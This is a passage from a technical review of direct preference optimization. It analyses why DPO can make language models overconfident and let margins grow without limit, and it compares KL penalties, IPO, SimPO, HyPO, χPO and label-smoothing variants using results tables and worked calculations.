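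Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, avoided this problem by measuring confidence in the meaning of an answer. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They compared Mistral-7B with an SFT version and a version trained with SFT and DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and worse calibrated than the other two. This is the best evidence that the DPO stage adds miscalibration about the content of answers as well as their wording.

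Their explanation rests on the training loss rather than on growing margins. If a model is 70% confident on questions that it gets right 60% of the time, it can reduce its next-token prediction loss by lowering its confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the loss. SFT uses the same loss, but the argument covers only questions like those in the training data. That may be why SFT still raised confident errors in Tülu 3. DPO's loss contains no penalty for miscalibration, so it doesn't correct overconfidence, whatever the cause. But it doesn't always produce overconfidence either. Instruction-tuned models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems.

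### Ten epochs of standard DPO

If growing margins cause overconfidence, longer DPO training should make it worse. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for ten epochs on 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. Its developer had already post-trained the model, and it made 1,615 confident errors before this run, so the experiment measures what more DPO adds to an already overconfident model.

| Epoch | Accuracy | Confident errors | Top-two gap | Calibration error |
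|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 3.61 | 0.282 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 | 3.92 | 0.324 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 2,045 | 4.12 | 0.354 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 4.38 | 0.391 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 4.51 | 0.410 |

The number of confident errors barely changed after one epoch but had risen by almost half by epoch 8. The model was also making more errors overall, but that explains little of the rise. If the share of wrong answers that were confident had stayed the same as at epoch 1, the model would have made about 1,750 confident errors at epoch 8. A wider top-two gap does not always bring more confident errors, since they fell by 272 between epochs 8 and 10 while the gap kept growing.

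The rise in calibration error is less certain. Another table in the paper reports the same 1,630 confident errors after the first epoch, but a calibration error of 0.377 instead of 0.282 and a top-two gap of 3.90 instead of 3.61. An overconfident model's calibration error is roughly its average confidence minus its accuracy, so the two values imply different changes in confidence. If 0.282 is right, average confidence rose from about 76% to 84% over the run. If 0.377 is right, average confidence was already about 85% after one epoch and did not rise, and the higher calibration error at epoch 10 comes entirely from lower accuracy.

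In the same paper, the link between margins and confident errors did not hold across datasets. After one epoch on UltraFeedback, the largest margin on the training pairs was 36.7, and the model made 1,630 confident errors. After one epoch on the same number of pairs from HH-RLHF, the largest margin was only 9.0, but the model made 1,718 confident errors. The number of confident errors evidently depends on the content of the pairs as well as on how far training separates them.

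Comparisons that keep the data the same give better evidence of a causal link. Lowering β from 0.20 to 0.05, which lets the model move further from the reference, raised confident errors after one epoch from 1,595 to 1,701, and capping the preference margin prevented the rise over ten epochs. Both changes also affect how far training moves the model overall, so they show that stronger DPO training adds confident errors, but not that the margin is the reason.

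Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth under DPO, and its top-two gap stayed near 2.20. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model's high initial uncertainty (a first-token entropy of 1.65 nats). But their theorem about runaway growth assumes a reference model that is highly uncertain about the answer, so Qwen3-8B is closer to a counterexample than to a harmless exception.

### From a pair of responses to other questions

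The theorem concerns a preference pair about a fact that the reference model has not learned. According to the theorem, DPO drives the margin between the two responses to infinity, and the top-two gap at the first token therefore goes to infinity too. The margin does go to infinity if the training data are separable, but this does not imply that the top-two gap does.

Suppose a model can start its answer with one of three tokens, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The chosen response starts with the first token and the rejected response with the third. If training keeps lowering only the third token's logit, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's grows without limit. But the model remains unsure between the first two tokens, because their probabilities approach only 0.57 and 0.43, and the gap between their log-probabilities stays at 0.29 nats.

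The theorem also concerns prompts in the training set, while the experiment measured confidence on test questions, and a check for overlap found only one of these in the training pairs. Any effect on the rest must therefore come from changes to weights shared across prompts. Training might scale up the output layer's logits for all prompts, as in the argument for unbounded margins, or concentrate probability on already likely tokens through the squeezing effect. It might also teach the model to answer more assertively.

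Temperature scaling is a rough test of the first possibility. It divides all of a model's logits by one number, chosen to make the model's confidence match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. If DPO had only multiplied the logits by a common factor, this division would undo the damage. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, tried it on three DPO-trained models answering multiple-choice questions. It reduced calibration error by 42% in a Tülu version of Llama-3.1-8B, 57% in Olmo 2-7B and 60% in Mistral-7B, so uniform sharpening could account for about half of the error. Some of that sharpening may come from stages before DPO.

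### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues explain the overconfidence by preference collapse. When a model trains on a pair, it comes to favor the chosen response more strongly than people do:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_w|x)+\pi(y_l|x)} > p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x).$$

They argue that this tendency carries over to new pairs, and then to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one of the letters A to D, whether or not that answer is correct.

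The inequality is common, but it doesn't require runaway margins. Its left side depends on how often the model produces each response, and its right side on how many judges prefer one to the other. With a small β, the two sides differ widely even at the exact RLHF optimum, so preference collapse can occur while every preference margin is finite and correct.

The carry-over from response pairs to answer letters is plausible, but the calibration results do not test it directly. Xiao and colleagues chose their models partly for their poor calibration. They left out Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B, which was decently calibrated in their tests, so their results do not show how common the problem is.

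This overconfidence was easy to reduce. Fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions lowered the Tülu model's calibration error from 0.195 to 0.024 on similar questions and from 0.121 to 0.069 on a different exam, without reducing accuracy. DPO had therefore not destroyed the information the model needed to tell easy questions from hard ones.

### A taste for assertive answers

People who compare responses may reward confidence for its own sake. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) cites a study by Hosking and colleagues, who found that human preference scores overvalue assertiveness relative to factual accuracy. A model trained on such scores will learn to sound sure, even if its margins stay small.

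In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for this bias by adding a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of a response and a low score (0 to 3) to another. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when the response was bad. So did a DPO-trained model when its log-ratios served as rewards. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still finds overconfidence and sycophancy in state-of-the-art reward models.

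The effect on trained models is less consistent. On a set of commonsense questions, models trained with reinforcement learning or DPO mostly rated their confidence near the top of a ten-point scale, while their SFT versions used more of the scale. But in the tests by Leng and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the calibration error of Llama-3-8B in nine of twelve settings, often while raising its accuracy. A model can report higher confidence and still be better calibrated if it also gets more answers right.

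DPO can also make a model worse at noticing its mistakes. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model that checked its own answers flagged 68% of its errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards. One explanation in the paper is that the preference pairs marked the chosen answers as correct, and the model generalized that signal to answers it should have been unsure about. Benchmarks add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who optimize for benchmark scores favor models that guess.

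If the chosen responses tend to sound more certain than the rejected ones, part of the weight change that widens the margins also makes the model sound more certain, increasingly so as training continues. Wide margins need not have this effect if the chosen responses are preferred for some other quality.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, came closest to testing DPO on data that reward correct answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, DPO and the reinforcement learning method GRPO for 1,600 steps each. All three runs used the same data, drawn from seven benchmark tasks and from questions about whether a given answer was correct.

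| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

(Averages over the seven tasks. Error detection is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

DPO reduced the calibration error, though much less than SFT did. Higher accuracy, to which Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement, cannot be the whole explanation, because on TriviaQA without supporting documents, calibration error fell from 0.255 to 0.172 while accuracy also fell slightly, from 54.2% to 53.3%. But DPO made confidence a slightly worse guide to which answers were wrong. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and was overconfident, so the result shows that DPO does not always make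 calibration worse, but not what it would do to a well-calibrated model.

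## What the KL penalty and the reference model hold back

The DPO loss contains no KL penalty that could stop the margins from growing. DPO is derived from an objective that does have one, meant to keep the trained model near the reference, but the derivation uses the penalty only to define a reward, β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. Training then fits that reward to the preference votes.

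The definition works for any model, however far it has moved from the reference model. For example, a model that writes the same sentence 99.9% of the time is the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective if the reward is β times the model's log-ratios. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) prove this for a broad class of penalties in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Optimality under the penalty therefore does not restrict a model unless something also limits the reward.

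### Infinite rewards

Azar and colleagues showed what happens without such a limit. They replace the reward with a function Ψ of the probability that judges prefer one response to another, and keep the KL penalty. The optimal model is then

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big]\Big).$$

If Ψ is the log-odds of the preference and Bradley-Terry holds, this is the optimum of both RLHF and DPO. When judges always prefer one of two responses, the log-odds of that preference are infinite. Dividing the exponent by any positive β leaves it infinite, so the other response gets zero probability.

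The log-odds also distort less extreme cases, since raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 91%. A bounded Ψ avoids both problems. If Ψ is the preference probability itself and the reference gives two responses equal probability, the optimal model produces the unanimous favorite 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 0.1. The strength of the penalty then controls how far the model moves from the reference, as intended. Azar and colleagues' own loss, IPO, is based on this idea.

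One experiment tested the diagnosis on three responses, A, B and C, with one vote per pair: A over B, B over C and A over C. The model had one logit per response and was trained for 18,000 Adam steps with each of ten random seeds. DPO ended with nearly all the probability on A for every β tested.

Two further experiments are less convincing. In one, DPO reportedly reduces the probability of a response that never wins to zero, but the printed dataset never compares that response with anything, so DPO would not have changed its logit. The dataset probably contains a mistake, because the prediction is sound. A response that loses every comparison has a fitted reward of minus infinity.

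The other experiment has four responses and preferences between 1% and 99%. Azar and colleagues report that DPO's result again did not depend on the coefficient β. But with exact preferences, DPO has a finite optimum here, which approaches the reference as β grows. They also report that DPO selected a response that wins fewer comparisons than another, although a Bradley-Terry fit to equally frequent comparisons always ranks responses by their wins. A small sample of votes might explain both results.

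### Why a separate reward model helps

RLHF uses the same votes and logistic loss, so a perfectly fitted reward model would also give infinite rewards. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers underfit the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite and lets the KL penalty balance them. At the RLHF optimum, the log-ratio gap is the reward difference divided by β, so finite rewards keep the gap finite however long reinforcement learning continues.

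Azar and colleagues offer this as an observation about practice and do not measure the underfitting. DPO runs are short too, so finite training can't fully explain the difference. In RLHF, developers train the reward model first, then freeze it and optimize the language model against it. In DPO the language model is also the reward model, so every extra training step can raise the rewards that the model is supposed to balance against the penalty.

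Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online Data* that bounded rewards limit how far the RLHF optimum can move from the reference model. If every reward lies between −R and R, the optimum's reverse KL from the reference is at most 2R/β. The optimum must score at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective, and the reference incurs no penalty. The optimum's penalty, which is β times the KL, therefore can't exceed its gain in reward, which is at most 2R. Assuming bounded rewards is realistic because clipping and normalizing rewards are standard steps in reinforcement learning.

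But a finite bound can still be very loose. With R = 5 and β = 0.1, it allows 100 nats. RLHF keeps the model close to the reference only when rewards are small compared with β.

### The reference as an offset

Inside DPO, the reference model sets a starting point and β sets a scale. Yang and colleagues write the RLHF optimum in a form that makes this clear. Let δ be the log-odds of producing the chosen response rather than the rejected one. Then

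$$\delta^* = \delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model produces the rejected response 20 times as often as the chosen one, so δ_ref is −3.0. Suppose also that 80% of judges prefer the chosen response, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.39. At β = 1, the reference matters a great deal: δ\* is −1.6, and the optimal model still produces the rejected response five times as often as the chosen one. At β = 0.1, the reference hardly matters, and the optimal model produces the chosen response about 52,000 times as often as the rejected one. If the pair has only a single vote instead of the 80% split, the reference has no influence on the optimum at either β.

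The offset can still matter in a run of ordinary length. A reference model may favor a short rejected response over a long chosen one by 100 nats. At β = 0.1, the preference margin must reach 10 before the model favors the chosen response, and by then the pair's gradient weight is only 0.00005. Yang and colleagues argue that training can become trapped before that point. Strictly speaking, training only slows down, but in the two-response calculation the margin does not reach 10 until t = 1.1 million, and few runs would last that long.

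### Removing the reference

SimPO, a method from 2024, drops the reference model altogether. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues give its loss as

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w|x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l|x)-\gamma\right),$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a positive target. The loss compares average log-probabilities per token, so a response doesn't lose merely because it is longer. Without a reference, a model also can't reduce the loss just by improving on a poor starting point. The loss on a pair becomes small only when the chosen response is clearly more likely per token than the rejected one.

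SimPO's target margin γ does not stop the margin between the two responses from growing. Subtracting γ shifts the logistic curve to the right, so a pair with equal average log-probabilities has a gradient weight of 0.73 at γ = 1 instead of 0.50, and the weight stays positive beyond the target. On separable data, the average log-probability of the rejected response can fall without limit and the loss falls with it, so SimPO has the same unbounded optimum as DPO.

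Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on the Mistral-7B model from their overconfidence experiments. Each run lasted one epoch and used 3,000 preference pairs.

| Model | Accuracy | Confident errors | Calibration error | Top-two gap | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 1,615 | 0.357 | 3.61 | 0.91 |
| SimPO | 45.4% | 1,687 | 0.390 | 3.80 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 47.1% | 1,641 | 0.378 | 3.92 | 0.80 |

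They conclude that the reference model has a stabilizing role. SimPO was less accurate than DPO and made more confident errors, but only 46 more across 22,267 questions. The first-token measurements suggest the opposite, because DPO widened the gap between the top two tokens more than SimPO did and left less uncertainty about the first token. SimPO also differs from DPO in length normalization and target, so we can't tell from this comparison which change caused the worse results. Training DPO with and without the reference term, and changing nothing else, would be a cleaner test.

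### A KL penalty with its own weight

If DPO's built-in penalty does not work, one can add a real one. The following calculation, which comes from no published experiment, does this for the smallest case: two responses, a uniform reference, one vote and β = 0.1. The loss becomes

$$\log(1+e^{-\beta h}) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where α is the weight of the penalty. If p = σ(h) is the probability of the chosen response, the two divergences and their slopes are

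$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \log 2 + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p), \qquad \text{slope } h\,p(1-p),$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi) = \log\cosh(h/2), \qquad \text{slope } \tfrac12\tanh(h/2).$$

The reverse KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, which it reaches when the model always produces the chosen response. At α = 0.1, the penalty can therefore add at most 0.069 to the total loss, while the DPO term can fall by 0.69. The slope of the reverse KL peaks at 0.22, near a gap of 1.5 nats, and then shrinks much faster than the slope of the DPO term. At this α, the total loss keeps falling as the gap grows, as it does without a penalty.

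| Weight α | Gap h with reverse KL | Chosen probability | Gap h with forward KL | Chosen probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | No limit | 100% | 29.4 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | No limit | 100% | 2.65 | 93% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 (local minimum) | 72% | 0.81 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 (local minimum) | 60% | 0.40 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 55% | 0.20 | 55% |

(Gap at which gradient flow from the reference stops.)

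With the reverse KL, a local minimum first appears near α = 0.21. Training that starts at the reference and takes small steps stops there, but the loss is still lower as the gap goes to infinity. At α = 0.25, the loss rises by only 0.01 between the local minimum and a gap of 2.5 nats, then keeps falling as the gap grows. A run with large steps could cross this barrier. The local minimum becomes the global one only near α = 0.99, where the penalty is so strong that the model chooses the better response just 55% of the time.

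The forward KL behaves differently because it averages over the reference model's responses, and here half of those are the rejected response. As the gap widens, its slope approaches one half, while the slope of the DPO loss goes to zero. Any positive α therefore gives a finite minimum, which for small α lies at a gap of about (1/β) log(2β/α − 1).

### Long responses

In one respect, the reverse KL is stronger than the two-response case suggests. Its cap is the negative log of the reference probability of the response on which the model concentrates. If the reference gives every token of a 200-token response a probability of 0.6, the whole response has a log-probability of −102, and a model that always writes it has a reverse KL of 102 nats. Even at α = 0.1, the penalty is 10.2, far more than the DPO loss could fall on one pair. A reverse-KL penalty can therefore keep a language model from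 repeating a single memorized answer.

The KL penalty can't stop the gap from growing, though, because the model can widen it by pushing the rejected response's probability toward zero. If that response has probability q under the reference, and the other responses keep their relative proportions, removing it adds only log(1/(1−q)) to the reverse KL. For q = 0.5, this is 0.69, as in the example. For q = 0.1 it is 0.11, and for a typical long response it is practically zero, so the gap can go to infinity with almost no increase in the penalty.

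The forward KL still gives a finite minimum, but at a very large gap. Its slope for the rejected response is about αq, which balances the slope of the DPO loss when the gap is roughly (1/β) log(β/(αq)). If log q is −102 and α and β are both 0.1, the gap is about 1,020 nats.

These figures assume that each response can change independently. In a language model, responses share weights, so lowering the probability of one also changes the probabilities of others, and a KL penalty resists those side effects. Any practical limit the penalty puts on margins probably comes from this sharing, so its size has to be measured by experiment.

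### Responses outside the data

Song and colleagues found another gap in DPO's protection, one that remains even when votes are noisy and rewards are finite. They analyze coverage, which is how well the responses in the data represent those a trained model might write. They need only three responses to show the gap. The reference model produces the first two but never the third.

Suppose DPO learns the rewards of the first two responses almost perfectly, but both are too low by 0.01. The error cancels in every comparison, so the loss doesn't change. But at β = 0.1, the error lowers both probabilities by a factor of e^(−0.1), and the missing 9.5% goes to the third response. Since the reference gives that response a probability of zero, the reverse KL is infinite. At β = 0.01, the same error would move 63% of the probability to the third response.

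RLHF with bounded rewards avoids this outcome because it measures the reverse KL on the model's own responses, so the penalty applies if the model starts writing the third response. DPO compares the trained and reference probabilities only on responses in the dataset. Song and colleagues show that IPO has the same weakness, so a finite margin on the training pairs does not by itself keep the rest of the distribution near the reference.

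Song and colleagues prove that DPO's guarantee requires global coverage, meaning that no permitted model may make any response more than C times as likely as the reference model does. RLHF needs such a bound only for models within the KL distance that its rewards allow. This requirement is weaker, but they note that a model at a moderate KL distance can still make a rare response exponentially more likely, so the constant in RLHF's guarantee can also be enormous.

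Real language models never give a response exactly zero probability, so their reverse KL is finite. In practice, the problem is that probability drifts toward text the reference would almost never write, and nothing in the loss detects this.

### Penalties on fresh samples

Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) adds to DPO a KL penalty measured on the model's own responses. At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of preference pairs and has the current model write responses to a batch of prompts. The penalty lowers the log-probability of each new response in proportion to the log-ratio of its probabilities under the current and reference models. These responses need no labels or reward model, but generating them slows training.

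They trained two Pythia models for one epoch on the TL;DR summarization data, with three random seeds for each method.

| Model | Method | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | Reverse KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The explicit penalty reduced the distance by 40% in the smaller model and 29% in the larger one, and the summaries improved. In a five-epoch run, HyPO also drifted less than DPO on held-out prompts. These results strongly suggest that DPO's implicit penalty allows a lot of avoidable drift. Even with HyPO, the distances are large for summaries of at most 53 tokens, averaging at least half a nat per token.

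The gains on a larger chat model were smaller. Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares models' answers to general instructions, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

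Song and colleagues did not report preference margins, so these results do not show that HyPO limits them. A penalty on fresh samples has little direct effect on the rejected responses, because the model soon stops generating them. Tracking the margins in runs with and without the penalty would show whether it limits them indirectly, through shared weights.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

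Huang, Zhan and colleagues strengthen the penalty by changing its form. Let z be the ratio of a response's trained probability to its reference probability. The reverse KL averages log z over the model's responses, and the chi-squared penalty averages z itself. If training makes a response 1,000 times as likely, the value that enters the average is 6.9 for the reverse KL and 1,000 for the chi-squared penalty.

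Their method, χPO, uses both penalties together and repeats the DPO derivation. The logarithm in the loss then becomes the link function

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z,$$

and the loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\phi(z_w)-\beta\phi(z_l)\big]\Big).$$

The clip holds the margin between −2R and 2R, where the true rewards lie between 0 and R.

For large z, the link function is close to z, so a response's probability grows roughly in proportion to its reward rather than exponentially. Up to constant factors, the optimal model can make a response at most 1 + R/β times as likely as the reference does, compared with e^(R/β) times under the KL penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are 11 and about 22,000.

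The protection is one-sided because φ(z) is close to log z as z approaches zero, as in DPO, so a rejected response can still lose probability without limit. If the data are separable, the unclipped loss therefore has no finite minimum. Clipping stops the margin on a pair from growing further, because the gradient becomes zero once the margin reaches 2R.

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the clip takes effect when φ(z_w) − φ(z_l) reaches 20. If only the chosen response's probability changes, χPO reaches the clip when that response is about 18 times as likely as under the reference. With DPO's logarithm and the same clip, it would have to be 485 million times as likely. If only the rejected response's probability changes, its log-probability must fall by about 19 nats under χPO and 20 with the logarithm. In the two-response example, the gap stops at 18 nats under χPO and 20 with the logarithm, so the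 limit on the gap there comes almost entirely from the clip.

χPO's main benefit is for responses that the data barely cover. Huang, Zhan and colleagues give an example with four responses. The reference model produces a safe one, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare ones are worth 1 and 0, but neither appears in the data, so the fitted reward may swap their values. If it does, and the reference model gives each rare response a probability of 5% and β is 0.1, their formulas imply that DPO produces the worthless response 94% of the time. With the same reward and β, χPO produces it 26% of the time and the safe response 72% of the time.

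Their theorem bounds how far the trained model's expected reward can fall below that of any other model π′. If C is the average of π′/π_ref over the responses of π′, then with n preference pairs and a suitable β, the shortfall is at most proportional to √(C/n). This bound depends on how well the reference covers π′ alone, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered model in the whole class. χPO should therefore do about as well as any model that the reference covers reasonably well.

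The theorem assumes that preferences follow Bradley-Terry, that the network can represent the optimal model, and that all the margins it can produce are bounded. The last assumption rules out unbounded growth from the start, though clipping enforces a bound within the loss. The guarantee also contains a factor of e^(2R), about 22,000 if rewards range up to 5, so it is more useful for showing how the error scales than for estimating its size on real data.

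A forward-KL penalty does not give the same protection. Several groups have proposed adding the average of log π over the reference model's responses to the DPO objective, under names such as DPO+SFT, which amounts to penalizing the forward KL. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that this can still fail on problems like the one with four responses. In the two-response calculation, the penalty gave a finite minimum for every α, so a method can keep the margin finite without being robust to poor coverage.

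### Quality against KL distance

A limit on distance is useful only if moving further eventually makes the model worse. The classic study of this is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preference labels. As they optimized against a smaller model, the gold reward first rose like the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, then fell. Rafailov, Chittepu and others (2024) reported the same rise and fall for direct methods, which have no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) summarize both results in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*.

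Huang, Zhan and colleagues varied β and the length of training on TL;DR with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

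At β = 0.05, DPO worked well for one epoch and then deteriorated. In a run evaluated every 250 steps, its win rate peaked after about half an epoch. At β = 0.005, where even a margin of 1 requires a gap of 200 nats, DPO was poor after one epoch and almost useless after four. β has no effect on the infinite optimum, but it evidently matters in real runs because it determines how far the model moves before training ends.

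χPO stayed closer to the reference at the same β and lost much less quality. That does not make it better at its best. A given β imposes a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO, and the highest win rates of the two methods, 56.5% and 55.8%, differ by less than the standard error of either. What χPO offers is a wider range of settings that work. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the link function from that of the clip.

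Aouad and colleagues ask how far a model should move, given the amount of preference data. In their theory, rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a reverse-KL budget of K nats, the average gain in true reward is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. Both parts of the bound resemble picking the best of many random draws. A budget of K nats allows roughly the best of e^K responses, and the average maximum of that many normal draws is about √(2K) standard deviations. But M comparisons contain information about at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm of that number, a larger distance can't add to the guaranteed gain and only exposes the model to errors in the fitted reward.

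The budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Even if every response suited every prompt, 300,000 comparisons would support only about 13 nats. The DPO models in Song and colleagues' experiments moved 45 and 69 nats, and a budget of 45 would take more than 10¹⁹ comparisons. These figures can be set against each other only roughly, because the theory treats responses as unrelated, so a comparison gives no information about new text, and because much of a trained model's KL distance may come from style changes that don't affect the reward. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that ordinary DPO moves models further than their data can justify.

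Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 or more pairs. For each small model, they generated up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, selected the one it scored highest, and recorded the highest gold reward across all sample sizes. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

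A curve in log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the smallest model, the data therefore support slow growth more firmly than they support the square root. The fits describe the size of the best gain, not the KL distance at which it occurs. Selecting from 8,192 samples corresponds to a distance of only 8 nats, and the experiments did not change any language model's weights. No one has tested whether DPO's best stopping distance follows the same logarithmic rule.

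## Objectives with a finite target margin

A KL penalty limits the log-ratio gap h only indirectly, through the probabilities of the two responses. Several methods limit it more directly by replacing DPO's logistic loss with one that reaches its minimum at a finite gap, even when a pair has only one vote.

### IPO's squared loss

The best known is identity preference optimization, or IPO. Azar and colleagues derived it by using the probability of winning a comparison as the reward, instead of the log-odds. The loss on each pair is

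$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2,$$

where τ takes the place of β. At τ = 0.1 the minimum lies at a gap of 5 nats, which multiplies the reference model's odds by 148. With β = 0.1, DPO still has a gradient weight of 0.38 at that gap.

The 2 in the denominator comes from counting every vote twice, once in each order. The target gap is 1/τ in the order chosen-rejected and 0 in the reverse order, and the sum of the two squared errors is smallest halfway between these targets, at 1/(2τ).

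If a share η of many votes favors one response, the best gap is (2η − 1)/(2τ). A 4-to-1 split therefore gives 3 nats at τ = 0.1, compared with 13.9 under DPO at β = 0.1. A finite target can still be large. At τ = 0.01, the target for a single vote is 50 nats.

The squared loss also shrinks a gap that exceeds the target, but it constrains only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses that the reference model produces equally often, where the data compare only the first two. Any model with the right ratio between those two minimizes the loss, whether their combined probability is 99% or 1%.

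A finite target doesn't correct wrong labels either. In the earlier example with accuracy and length, one mislabelled pair among 100 drove the weights toward a direction in which length counts twice as much as accuracy. If a squared loss gives every pair in that example the same target margin, m, then weights of m for accuracy and 2m for length meet all the targets exactly, so length still counts twice as much. But the finite target does limit how strongly the model prefers the wrong response. In IPO the margin τh is always 0.5 at the target, so the model's wrong preference on the mislabelled pair stops at 62% instead of approaching 100%.

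### Softened and corrected labels

Label smoothing keeps the logistic loss but treats each vote as right only with probability 1 − ε:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta h)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta h).$$

This is the loss for a pair in which a share 1 − ε of the votes went to the chosen response, so its minimum lies at

$$\beta h = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

For ε = 0.1, the target margin is 2.2. At β = 0.1, this is a gap of 22 nats, or odds of 3.5 billion to 1 if the reference model had no preference. The gap is finite, but the model would practically never choose the rejected response over the chosen one. Lowering the target to IPO's 5 nats at the same β would require ε = 0.38. The pull back toward the target is also weak, because the slope of the loss beyond it never exceeds ε.

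Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, suggest smoothing as an option when each pair has one vote. They also cite a 2024 method by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, robust DPO, which assumes that a known share ε of the labels are flipped. It sounds similar but does nearly the opposite. Robust DPO uses the loss

$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta h)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta h)}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

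whose average over randomly flipped labels equals the DPO loss on the true ones. If 80% of the recorded votes favor a response and 10% of votes are flipped, the true share is 87.5%, and the best margin rises from 1.39 to 1.95.

The correction for noise is right when a pair has many votes. On a single vote, it makes the divergence faster than in DPO, because the slope of the loss no longer shrinks toward zero as the margin grows. The slope with respect to the margin becomes −σ(−βh) − ε/(1 − 2ε), so for ε = 0.1 its magnitude never falls below 0.125, however wide the gap. In the two-response calculation with β = 0.1, the gap at t = 10,000 would be about 270 nats instead of 53.

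Kim and colleagues' own method, DPO-PRO, requires a soft score q for each pair, such as the share of repeated queries in which an AI judge picked the first response. It then trains on the least favorable probability within

$$q \pm \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)},$$

where ρ sets the width of the range. For q = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, the target margin corresponds to a preference of 81% instead of 90%, and the gap at β = 0.1 is 14 nats. For any q between 35% and 65%, the loss at this ρ is lowest at a gap of zero, so the pair has no lasting effect. When q is exactly 0 or 1, as with single votes, the range has no width and DPO-PRO is ordinary DPO. Its finite targets come from the soft scores.

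They trained Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, on UltraFeedback with three levels of label noise. They then used a reward model to compare Phi-3-mini's answers with the dataset's chosen responses.

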